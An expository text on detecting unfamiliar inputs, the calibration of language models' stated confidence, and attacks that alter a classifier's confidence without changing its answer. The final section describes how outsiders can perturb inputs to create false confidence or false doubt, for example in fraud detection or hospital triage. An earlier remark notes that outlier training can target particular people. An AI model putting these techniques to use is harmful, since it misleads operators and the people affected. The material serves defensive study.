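Researchers call the task of recognising unfamiliar inputs out-of-distribution detection. The simplest detector is the confidence threshold used for abstention. Researchers usually compare detectors by two measures.

The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Suppose two familiar photographs have confidences of 0.9 and 0.7 and two unfamiliar ones have 0.8 and 0.4. The familiar photograph has the higher confidence in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. Because the AUROC covers all thresholds, it doesn't show how a detector performs at the threshold an operator would choose.

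The false-positive rate at 95 percent recall, or FPR@95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass as familiar at the threshold where 95 percent of familiar inputs pass. Some researchers instead set the threshold to catch 95 percent of unfamiliar inputs and measure the share of familiar inputs flagged by mistake. Lower is better under both conventions, but the figures are not interchangeable.

The example from the previous section shows what such a figure means in practice. Acting on all 10,000 cases cost 19,500, while reviewing only the 500 unfamiliar ones cost 12,000. Suppose instead that a detector chooses the cases for review, that its threshold is set to pass 95 percent of familiar cases, and that within each group it flags right and wrong answers equally often.

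| FPR@95 of the detector | Familiar cases reviewed | Unfamiliar cases reviewed | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 475 | 200 | 18,400 |
| 10% | 475 | 450 | 14,650 |
| 0% | 475 | 500 | 13,900 |

A detector with an FPR@95 of 60 percent saves 1,100 of the 7,500 that perfect knowledge would save, and most of the cases it sends for review don't need it.

### Training on outliers

If a network is confident on unfamiliar inputs because training never penalises it, an obvious remedy is to add such a penalty. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, did so with an auxiliary collection of outliers, images or texts that belong to none of the classes. Their method, outlier exposure, minimises

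$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\bigl[-\ln p_y(x)\bigr] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\Bigl[-\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \ln p_c(x')\Bigr].$$

The left-hand term is the usual training loss on labelled examples $x$. The right-hand term is a penalty on outliers $x'$ that is smallest when the output is uniform. $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. With three classes, the penalty is 1.10 for a uniform output and 3.08 for the output (0.98, 0.01, 0.01). The penalty applies to whatever data the trainer selects, so it can also make a model uncertain about particular people or a group that someone wants to turn away.

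Hendrycks and colleagues trained image networks normally, then fine-tuned them briefly with this objective and a $\lambda$ of 0.5. They tested detection on kinds of outliers the networks had not seen in either stage. Their false-alarm rate is the share of familiar images flagged at the threshold that catches 95 percent of outliers.

| Familiar data | AUROC before | AUROC after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
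|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 98.0% | 100.0% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| Objects, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 89.3% | 97.8% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| Objects, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 73.1% | 87.9% | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Objects, 200 classes (Tiny ImageNet) | 64.9% | 92.2% | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Scenes, 365 classes (Places365) | 66.5% | 90.6% | 63.5% | 28.2% |

Text classifiers improved as well. Training on one set of outliers often helped networks detect very different ones. For example, the house-number network became better at detecting emojis, although its training outliers were all natural photographs.

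The choice of outliers matters a great deal. Networks trained on artificial noise quickly memorised it and became no better at detecting other kinds of outliers. The variety of the outliers mattered more than their number. Fifty thousand images from a collection of 80 million worked almost as well as the larger sample, whereas the ten classes of CIFAR-10 hardly helped a CIFAR-100 network.

Hein and colleagues developed a similar method at about the same time, but used noise as the outliers. In its stronger form, the training procedure searches around each noise image for the nearby image with the highest confidence and applies the penalty there. This lowered their CIFAR-10 network's average confidence from 1.00 to 0.11 on such worst-case noise and from 0.80 to 0.26 on house numbers, without reducing accuracy on familiar images. However, average confidence on photographs of the CIFAR-100 classes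 stayed at 0.76. Training on noise made the network less confident on images that look nothing like photographs of objects, but not on photographs of objects outside its classes.

### Guaranteeing low confidence

Outlier exposure changes a ReLU network's weights but not its architecture, so the theorem still applies. Rashid and colleagues confirmed this with random inputs scaled up by a factor of 10,000. At a threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar images, networks trained with outlier exposure also accepted between 57 and 100 percent of these inputs, depending on the dataset. Guaranteeing low confidence on such inputs requires changing how the network computes its output.

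Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards Neural Networks That Provably Know When They Don't Know*, combine the network with two density models, which estimate how common inputs like $x$ are among familiar data, $q_{\text{in}}(x)$, and among outliers, $q_{\text{out}}(x)$. With equal weight on both, the final probability of class $c$ is

$$\hat{p}_c(x) = w(x)\,p_c(x) + \bigl(1 - w(x)\bigr)\frac{1}{C}, \qquad w(x) = \frac{q_{\text{in}}(x)}{q_{\text{in}}(x) + q_{\text{out}}(x)}.$$

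Where familiar data are much more common than outliers, $w$ is close to 1 and the network's own probabilities barely change. Where outliers are much more common, $w$ is close to 0 and the output is nearly uniform. The predicted class stays the same because the order of the classes never changes.

Both density models are mixtures of Gaussian bell curves, and training forces the curves for outliers to be wider than those for familiar data. Far from the centre, a wide bell curve is always higher than a narrow one, so $w$ tends to 0 in every direction. In the example with logits $2x$ and $-x$, suppose familiar data follow a bell curve of width 1 around zero and outliers one of width 2. At $x = 5$, combining the network with the density models lowers confidence from 0.9999997 to 0.5001. At $x = 1$, where the two densities are similar, confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.76. Meinke and Hein prove that,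 for any $\epsilon$ above zero, no class has a probability above $(1 + \epsilon)/C$ beyond a distance they can calculate from the fitted curves.

The same formula sets an upper limit on confidence throughout a neighbourhood of a given input. For 200 noise images per dataset, Meinke and Hein calculated the largest neighbourhood in which their method's confidence could not exceed 1.1 times the uniform value. They then searched these neighbourhoods for images that other methods would accept. With outlier exposure, every search on all five datasets found an image on which the network was more confident than on the median familiar image. Testing on randomly drawn noise would have missed this failure.

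The guarantee adds little for realistic outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar ones, the method had an AUROC of 94.2 percent, compared with 95.3 percent for outlier exposure and 87.3 percent for ordinary training. Photographs of unknown objects lie close to photographs of known ones, where the guarantee puts no useful limit on confidence.

Rashid and colleagues get their guarantee from an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. Its logit is a positively weighted sum of the squares of the last hidden layer's activations, plus a constant. The ordinary logits grow only in proportion to the activations, so the extra logit always overtakes them far enough from the data. Suppose the extra class in the running example has the logit $0.1x^2$. At $x = 30$ the logits are 60, −30 and 90, and the network flags the input as unfamiliar with near certainty. But at $x =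 10$ they are 20, −10 and 10, which still gives the ordinary class a confidence of 0.99995. How far out the extra logit becomes the largest depends on the weights that training finds. To bring that point closer to the data, Rashid and colleagues train the extra class on auxiliary outliers.

The method rejected every input scaled by 10,000, but the results were again different for realistic outliers. The table gives the average FPR@95 over six sets of unfamiliar images, for networks trained from scratch.

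| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 51.1% | 77.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 11.7% | 60.2% |
| Extra class with an ordinary logit | 5.7% | 27.5% |
| Extra class with squared activations | 6.0% | 25.9% |

The ordinary extra class does about as well despite having no guarantee, so the improvement on realistic images comes from training an extra class on outliers, and the squares matter only far from the data.

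### Where detection fails now

These methods solved the problem that Hein and colleagues had posed, but their success was on small images, and detecting unfamiliar inputs in general remains an open problem. Li, Lu and colleagues examined 14 networks, including newer and larger designs, trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Detectors based on the logits had an average FPR@95 of over 60 percent. A text model that judges whether one sentence follows from another was right 96 percent of the time on familiar data, but a detector based on its uncertainty accepted more than 90 percent of the examples from two other language datasets as familiar.

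Li and colleagues argue that such detectors measure the wrong quantity, because low confidence can also come from ambiguity. The networks had high uncertainty on familiar photographs that showed objects from several classes, and when the researchers compared only these photographs with unfamiliar images, the AUROC fell to around 0.6. Conversely, the network they tested was as certain about pictures of striped textures, which belonged to none of the classes, as about familiar photographs.

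Detecting unfamiliar inputs from a network's activations instead of its output can still fail, because the network may never have learned to distinguish them from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it with dogs. The activations for dogs and cats overlapped so much that a detector based on distance between activations had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Larger networks trained on more varied data learn more distinctions, but the improvement is slow. Even for the largest they tested, a detector trained directly on both familiar and unfamiliar images fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult test. Such a detector is not available in practice, because it requires knowing the outliers in advance.

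The same difficulty limits the extra class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". The network then flagged bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as "anything else", but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. An extra class is therefore most useful where an operator can predict which unfamiliar inputs will turn up, as with the keratoses in the skin study above.

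Outlier exposure can also make a network less accurate on altered versions of familiar images, an effect its original tests did not measure. Hendrycks and colleagues chose $\lambda$ so that accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed. Li and colleagues applied the method to a CIFAR-10 network with a different set of outliers and tested it on altered images whose correct labels had not changed. Accuracy was more than 10 percent lower than with ordinary training. A hospital that replaces its scanner wants correct diagnoses from the new images, and a network that has learned to give low confidence to all unusual images may do worse on them. *OODBench* (2026) describes a shift in recent research from detecting new categories to detecting inputs that the model misclassifies, which is closer to what an operator needs to know.

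Which images are unfamiliar also depends on the training data. *LAION-C* (2025) notes that blur and compression artefacts, which standard tests use to make images unfamiliar, are common in the web-scale collections used to train current vision models. A model may therefore score well on those tests only because it has seen the distortions before. On a new set of distortions, the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers, so some current models can classify unusual images well without needing to flag them.

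Smaller, specialised classifiers remain common in medicine and industry. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs to such classifiers, using medical and industrial images that contained foreign objects or marks. Most methods did better when a mark resembled the part of the image that the classifier relies on. This is surprising, because one would expect the marks that look least like the training data to be the easiest to detect. For a network that classifies reddish skin lesions, one widely used method had a 31.5 percent higher AUROC for red ink on the skin than for black ink. None of the 40 methods exceeded an AUROC of 75 percent on green, purple or black ink.

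An experiment with chest X-rays supports the idea that the detector depends on which features the classifier uses. Anthony and colleagues trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright, and added small squares to the images. Bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. When they darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks, dark squares were easier to detect.

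Confidence-based methods were less sensitive to colour than activation-based ones. On the skin images, AUROC dropped by an average of 1.5 percentage points for confidence-based methods and 7.1 for activation-based methods. But the confidence-based methods were often poor detectors to begin with. For colour charts in skin photographs, none of them exceeded 77 percent, while the best activation-based methods reached 97.

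The ink marks that detectors miss still lowered the skin classifier's accuracy, by about 20 percentage points for purple ink and about 9 for black. Varying the colours heavily during training did not reliably close the gap, and it reduced accuracy on clean images by 5.5 points. Removing the most colour-sensitive directions from the activations worked better for several methods, but finding those directions required examples of the marks. A clinic that tests its detector only with red ink could conclude that the detector works and still receive confident diagnoses from photographs marked in purple.

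## Do current language models know when they are likely to be wrong?

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it works like a classifier whose classes are all the tokens in its vocabulary, with a softmax probability for each. A user wants to know how likely the whole answer is to be right, but no single output of the model gives that probability. The available estimates are informative, and for some recent models they are close to calibrated on some tests, but they vary a great deal with the kind of question and the way one asks.

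### Three ways to obtain a confidence

Token probabilities are easiest to use on multiple-choice questions. The researcher asks the model for a letter, reads the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D, and rescales them to add up to one. In a variant called P(True), the researcher shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads the probability of the token "true".

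A simpler way is to ask the model to state its confidence, either as a percentage or as a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high" that the researcher converts into a number. The researcher can also ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If seven of ten answers name the same year, the confidence in that year is 0.7. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that stated confidence is often the practical choice, because many commercial models do not expose their token probabilities and repeated sampling multiplies the cost. A researcher with access to the model's activations can also train a probe on them.

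The three measures can disagree because they measure different things. A token probability is the chance of the next token given the text so far. If a model reasons for a paragraph and writes "so the answer must be C" before giving its letter, the probability of C will be close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. Moore and colleagues ran into this problem. A stated percentage is generated text, and *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models learn how people express confidence, not how often people are right when they express it. Agreement measures consistency, so a misconception repeated in all ten answers gets a confidence of 1.

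A model's stated confidence can differ widely from its token probabilities, and either can be higher. Moore and colleagues found that token probabilities were somewhat higher than stated confidence for GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) found the opposite when they gave the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 medical questions with the correct option removed. Its stated confidence averaged 0.97, while the token probability of its chosen option averaged 0.28, barely above the 0.25 that each of four equally likely options would get. The model gave the appropriate response to only 16 percent of these questions, so both measures were too high.

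### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

In a study published in May 2026, Moore and colleagues compared 11 models on six question sets. On average, the models stated a confidence of 88 percent but were right 79 percent of the time. The question sets covered general knowledge, science, logic puzzles from a law school entrance test (LSAT), reading comprehension from a college entrance test (SAT), the detection of false answers, and life expectancy. Five of the models were reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4. The other six were the chat models DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3, and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

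This average conceals errors in both directions, as two of the models show.

| Test | Model | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT logic puzzles | GPT-4o | 86% | 36% |
| LSAT logic puzzles | o3 | 82% | 97% |
| SAT reading | GPT-4o | 79% | 93% |
| SAT reading | o3 | 76% | 98% |

The two models stated similar confidence on the logic puzzles, although one solved nearly all of them and the other about a third. Psychologists have long observed the same pattern in people, overconfidence on hard tasks and underconfidence on easy ones, and call it the hard-easy effect.

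Different tests differ in more than difficulty, so Moore and colleagues built one, LifeEval, in which they could vary difficulty alone. A typical question gives a man's current age as at least 25 and asks how old he will be when he dies, and how likely the guess is to fall within five years of the truth. The researchers vary the sex, the age and the allowed margin, which is 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They calculate the true probability from United States life tables. For a guess $k$, a margin $r$ and a current age $a$, it is

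$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i\,q_i, \qquad S_i = \prod_{j=a}^{i-1}(1 - q_j),$$

where $q_i$ is the probability that a person who reaches age $i$ dies at that age, and $S_i$ is the probability of surviving from age $a$ to age $i$. The difficulty of a question is one minus the success probability of the best possible guess.

With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2 percent and their chance of success was 9.6 percent. With a margin of 20 years, their confidence was 80.5 percent and their chance of success was 92.0 percent. Confidence rose with the chance of success, but only a little more than half as much.

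Moore and colleagues also measured how steeply each model's overconfidence rises with difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as fast as the chance of success, and a slope of 1 means confidence doesn't change with difficulty. The slope was 0.996 for Claude Haiku 3, whose confidence averaged 80 percent and hardly changed with difficulty. The slope averaged 0.73 for the chat models and 0.17 for the reasoning models.

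Some reasoning models may have memorised the life tables. An automated check found clear use of specific values from the tables in more than 70 percent of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it found almost no such use in the answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose slope was also low, at 0.18. The hard-easy effect persisted in the answers that showed no sign of memorisation.

### How much of the pattern is noise?

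A model can show a hard-easy effect and still be well calibrated. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of the easy questions in a test correctly and 50 percent of the hard ones, and the test has equal numbers of each. If the model cannot tell them apart and states 70 percent confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, because it is right on 70 percent of all questions. But when the questions are sorted by difficulty, it is 20 points overconfident on the hard ones and 20 points underconfident on the easy ones.

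The same happens, to a lesser degree, whenever confidence is a noisy signal of difficulty, and Moore and colleagues favour this explanation. The limits of the scale add to the effect, since an estimate for a nearly certain answer can err further downwards than upwards. The average also depends on the choice of questions. The model in the example would look overconfident throughout on a test of only hard questions.

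LifeEval can help separate noise from a real fault because each question states the margin that largely determines its difficulty. The ECE also helps because it sorts answers by confidence instead of difficulty, so the model in the example would have an ECE of zero. The reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.04 on LifeEval, and their average confidence of 53.5 percent was close to their success rate of 54.2 percent. Noise could account for most of what remains of their hard-easy effect. The chat models had an average ECE of 0.15 and were 14 points overconfident overall. Random errors that cancel out would not produce that result, and the chat models were given the margin.

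### Higher confidence in their own answers

Part of the excess confidence comes from the training that turns a language model into an assistant. A base model has only learned to continue text. Instruction tuning then trains it to follow requests, usually in a chat template, which marks where the user's and the assistant's messages begin and end. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (June 2026) separated the effects of the tuning and the template in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They tested six open-weight models, two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For each model, they ran the base version, the tuned version with a plain prompt, and the tuned version with the chat template.

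The table gives the average ECE over the six models. This ECE covers the confidence in all four options, including those the model would not choose, so the values are not comparable with those from LifeEval.

| Source of the confidence | Base model | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
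| Verbal scale | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Instruction tuning causes most of the loss of calibration under every measure. When confidence is measured by token probabilities, tuning adds 13.1 percentage points to the ECE and the template adds 2.7. Calibration worsens even though tuning raises accuracy by 3.7 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier research that offers a reason: the reward models used in such training tend to score confident answers higher, whether or not they are correct.

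The template also affects how confident a model is in a given answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer either in the assistant's message, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message, and then measured the model's confidence in it. On average, models reported higher confidence in their "own" answers, by 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with a stated percentage and 27 with the verbal scale. The paper's headline figure of "up to 26%" is close to the average for the verbal scale, on which individual models ranged from 2.5 points for the larger Llama 3.1 to 46 points for the larger Qwen3. In a smaller check on GPT-5.2, the differences on the same three measures were 8, 11 and 22 points.

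The researchers put each of the four options in the assistant's message in turn, so the model would not have picked at least three of the four answers attributed to it. Attribution alone was enough to raise confidence, though in the percentage version the wording also changed slightly, from "the answer" to "your answer", which may have contributed. Confidence rose for both right and wrong answers. Some wrong answers got a confidence near zero when they came from the user and up to 60 percent when they came from the assistant.

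Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking the model how confident it is in that answer. This requires no retraining and lowered the ECE on MMLU by 10 to 26 points on average, depending on the measure, but it does not remove the overconfidence. Only one of the four options can be correct, so their confidences should add up to 100 percent. They added up to between 198 and 315 percent when the answers were presented as the assistant's, and to between 135 and 243 percent when they were presented as the user's.

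### Confident errors that stay stable

Asking a model again in slightly different words is a common way to check an answer. It works if errors are fragile, meaning that a small change leads the model to a different answer. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) tested in August 2026 whether confident errors are more fragile than confident correct answers. GPT-4.1 mini first answered 532 yes-or-no factual questions. It was right on 64 percent, and on 21 percent it was wrong with a stated confidence of at least 0.8.

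Okutomi then ran 40 of the questions with confident errors and 40 with confident correct answers through three small open-weight models. He added slight random noise to each model's internal representation of the question and measured how much the activations at the last token changed.

| Model | Movement, confidently correct | Movement, confidently wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.82 | 17.11 |
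| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 8B) | 14.98 | 15.26 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.51 | 4.51 |

None of the differences was distinguishable from zero. Okutomi tested two models with reworded questions that kept the same meaning, and the result was the same. A model can give the same answer after every small change to a question and still be wrong. If many errors are like this, repeated sampling will make those wrong answers look reliable.

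The evidence for this is indirect. The labels "right" and "wrong" come from GPT-4.1 mini, and the other three models may well have answered some questions differently. Their own errors could be more fragile. The experiment also measured movement inside the network, not whether the answer changed.

When Okutomi told GPT-4.1 mini to abstain on questions too vague to answer responsibly, its confident errors fell from 21 to 3 percent of all questions. But the model then answered only 43 percent of the questions, and its accuracy on those it answered rose only from 64 to 74 percent.

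### Answers without sufficient information

In another study from August 2026, Tahermazandarani and colleagues used 500 questions from Indian medical entrance examinations to test whether GPT-5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B notice that something is missing.

In their first experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues added warnings to the questions, the strongest of which said that the information might be insufficient for a definite diagnosis. Stated confidence hardly changed, falling from 0.91 to 0.90 for GPT-4o and from 0.81 to 0.80 for GPT-5. The researchers regard this as a failure to take in uncertainty. However, they had not removed any clinical details, and accuracy stayed about the same, so a calibrated model would have had little reason to lower its confidence. GPT-5 was slightly underconfident, with an accuracy of 0.83 to 0.84 at both ends of the range of warnings.

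In the second, more informative experiment, the researchers removed the correct option from every question and added one that read "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". They counted choosing any other option as an error, and as a confident error if the model's stated confidence was above 0.8.

| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Average stated confidence | Confident errors |
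|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 0.86 | 43% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37% | 0.87 | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 0.69 | 19% |
| Llama 3 8B | 16% | 0.97 | 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 1.00 | 76% |

GPT-5 abstained half as often as GPT-4o but made fewer than half as many confident errors, because its confidence fell from 0.81 to 0.69 when the correct option was missing. Sending every answer with confidence below 0.8 to a doctor would catch most of GPT-5's mistakes but very few of Llama's. Abstaining and reporting low confidence are therefore separate safeguards, and one can work when the other fails.

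The abstention figures probably overstate the fault, because the extra option was not quite accurate. A question might still contain all the facts needed for a diagnosis that had been removed from the list, and the correct response would then have been "none of the above". The experiment shows what models do when no listed answer is right, as happened to the skin classifier that had no category for keratoses, but not how they respond when a patient's record lacks a test result.

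### The newest models

In July 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested the stated confidence of 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better. Calibrated guessing, which means picking one of four options at random and stating 25 percent confidence, scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 0.103, and Opus was underconfident on all four types of question. Five of the 15 models did worse than calibrated guessing, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so a model can do worse than calibrated guessing and still be well calibrated. For example, a model that is right half the time and always states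 50 percent is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25. That is the worst expected score for a perfectly calibrated model, so Flash-Lite's 0.367 shows that its confidence was badly wrong.

For models released later in 2026, the available results mostly concern abstention. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers but not abstentions. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 update from the testing company Artificial Analysis, reports a net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) and a hallucination rate (the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct).

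Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 percent, and a net score of 46, so it answered about 22 percent of the questions wrongly, or roughly 70 percent of those it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11 percent, which implies that it got about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong, and gave no full answer to the rest. When Fable gave a full answer, it was right about three times in four, compared with more than nine times in ten for Carbon. Fable is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good.

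Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent. The rate leaves out correct answers, so it does not measure how often a model declines questions it could have answered.

Some newer models abstain less than their predecessors. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 answers more often when uncertain than Opus 4.8 did, which raised its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience by 14 points to 50 percent, even though its overall score improved. According to Anthropic's September 2026 system card, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often on factual questions than Mythos 5, and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. How readily a model answers seems to depend on training choices as well as its ability to recognise what it knows.

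### What carries over from classifiers with fixed labels

On a multiple-choice question, a language model is close to a four-label classifier, and calibration, ECE and confidence thresholds apply to it in the same way. Recalibration on labelled examples also applies, even to numerical answers. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, April 2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to estimate population statistics and give ranges with a 95 percent probability of containing the true values. The ranges contained the true values only 9 to 44 percent of the time, depending on the model and its settings. More reasoning effort did not consistently help.

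The researchers corrected the ranges with conformal prediction. For 30 percent of the answers, they divided each error by the width of the stated range and found the value that about 95 percent of these ratios did not exceed. They used this value to set new ranges for the remaining answers. If the value is 2, an estimate of 40 percent with a range from 35 to 45 gets a new range from 20 to 60. For most models and topics, the new ranges contained the truth close to 95 percent of the time. The method makes ranges more reliable by widening them. Like temperature scaling, it needs labelled questions of the same kind as those the model will face.

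Other properties of classifiers do not carry over to language models. Stated percentages, unlike softmax probabilities, need not add up to 100, and free text has no fixed list of classes. "Paris" and "the French capital" are the same answer in different tokens, so each wording can have a low probability even if the model almost always names the right city. Without a fixed list of classes, there is also no obvious counterpart to the uniform output, so a model has to express complete ignorance in words.

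Raising the temperature never changes a classifier's answer, but it can change the text a language model writes, and therefore its answer, because the model usually draws each token at random according to its probability.

A fixed-label classifier reports a probability with every answer, but a chatbot normally reports one only when asked. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can score well on calibration and still make many avoidable errors if its confidence never affects what it writes.

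## Can an outsider change a model's confidence without changing its answer?

Yes, because the answer depends only on which class has the highest probability, while confidence depends on how high that probability is. The earlier example with logits $2x$ and $-x$ favours the first class for every positive $x$, but its confidence is 0.65 at $x = 0.2$, 0.95 at $x = 1$ and 0.998 at $x = 2$. The two classes tie at $x = 0$, the decision boundary. Someone who can alter the input slightly can lower the confidence by moving the input towards the boundary or raise it by moving the input away, and the answer stays the same as long as the input doesn't cross the boundary.

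### How a ranking fails while accuracy holds

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) illustrates this with a classifier of cats and dogs whose user keeps only its most confident answers. The classifier mistakes one dog for a cat, but the user discards this answer because it has the lowest confidence. An attacker then moves the correctly classified photographs closer to the decision boundary and the misclassified dog further away. The table shows this with invented figures for five photographs.

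| Photograph | Answer | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| 2 | correct | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 3 | correct | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| 4 | correct | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 5 (dog classified as a cat) | wrong | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The attack leaves accuracy at 80 percent. With a threshold of 0.75, the classifier returns four answers before the attack, all correct, and only the wrong one afterwards. Lowering the threshold to 0.65 brings back three correct answers, but then only 75 percent of the returned answers are correct, compared with 80 percent if the user accepts everything.

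The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) scores the whole ranking. It is the average of the error rates when the user accepts only the most confident answer, then the two most confident, and so on until all are accepted. In the example, it rises from 0.04 to 0.46.

The damage is similar on real networks. Galil and El-Yaniv tested several on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. For ResNet-50, a widely used design, changing each pixel by at most half a percent of the brightness range raised the AURC from 0.070 to 0.555, while accuracy stayed at 76.01 percent. Another network, EfficientNet, was wrong on 22 percent of the photographs. After the attack, nearly all of the 20 percent of answers it was most confident in were wrong. In these tests, the attacker had full access to the network. An attacker who could see only ResNet-50's answers still raised its AURC to 0.437 by using similar networks as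 a guide.

Averaging several networks gave some protection. The table shows the AURC for a single ResNet-50 and for groups of them. It lists the largest permitted change to a pixel as a share of the brightness range.

| Networks averaged | No attack | Change up to 0.05% | Change up to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.269 | 0.555 |
| 3 | 0.065 | 0.177 | 0.533 |
| 5 | 0.064 | 0.155 | 0.523 |
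| 10 | 0.063 | 0.134 | 0.511 |

Using ten networks halves the AURC under the smaller attack but makes little difference under the larger one, whose changes to the image are still far too faint to see.

A network trained on CIFAR-10 with a built-in option to abstain was no more resistant to the attack. Before the attack, it answered about 78 percent of the images and got 0.67 percent of those wrong. The attack raised that error rate to 8.29 percent, which means the network now answered almost every image it misclassified.

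### False confidence and false doubt

The attack on the cats and dogs combines two separate harms: errors with falsely high confidence go unchecked, and reviewers are unnecessarily sent correct answers because the classifier's confidence in them is falsely low.

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, illustrate misplaced confidence and artificially induced uncertainty with a bank that looks for fraud in a network of transactions. If the system wrongly classifies a fraudster as legitimate, the fraudster can raise its confidence in the wrong answer by adding transactions with trusted accounts. If the system has correctly identified the fraudster, trading with a mixture of honest and fraudulent accounts might lower the fraud score from 99 to 60 percent. The verdict is still "fraud", but the score may now be too low for an automatic block, which would give the fraudster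 more time while the case waits for human review.

In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, misplaced confidence cost the operator more per case than a needless review, but reviewing every familiar case cost more in total. An attacker who can alter many inputs may therefore do more damage by causing false doubt than by causing misplaced confidence. If the reviewers can't keep up, they will also have less time for the cases that really are doubtful.

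The two-sided attack requires the attacker to know which answers are right, a weakness Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge, but one-sided attacks don't. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an attacker who tries to overload a hospital by raising the uncertainty on every patient's data. An attacker who wants to bankrupt a lender can raise confidence in every approval and lower it in every refusal, whether or not the applicants would repay.

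An operator who monitors only overall accuracy will not notice any of this. Comparing accuracy above and below the confidence threshold would reveal it, but only once the true outcomes are known, which for a loan can take years. The model stays the same in all these cases, unlike when its owner lowers its confidence on purpose. An outsider can also alter inputs to restore confidence that a provider has removed to protect someone.

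### Does adversarial training help?

Adversarial training is the standard defence against small input changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer. It trains the network on copies of the training examples that have been altered to maximise the loss. Ledda and colleagues found that it also helps protect the model's confidence, but makes the model underconfident.

Their theory covers two classes. Suppose that a share $z$ of the inputs like a given one belong to the first class. With enough data, ordinary training leads a classifier to report $z$. If an attacker can shift the reported probability by up to $\beta$ in either direction, adversarial training leads it to report

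$$\alpha = z - \beta(2z - 1).$$

With $z = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the classifier reports 0.74. The attacker can move this only between 0.54 and 0.94, so they can't change the answer, but the classifier is underconfident by 0.16 even when nobody attacks it. The lower starting point makes false confidence harder to produce. False doubt is also harder to produce, because with two classes uncertainty is greatest at the boundary, and adversarial training works by keeping inputs from reaching it.

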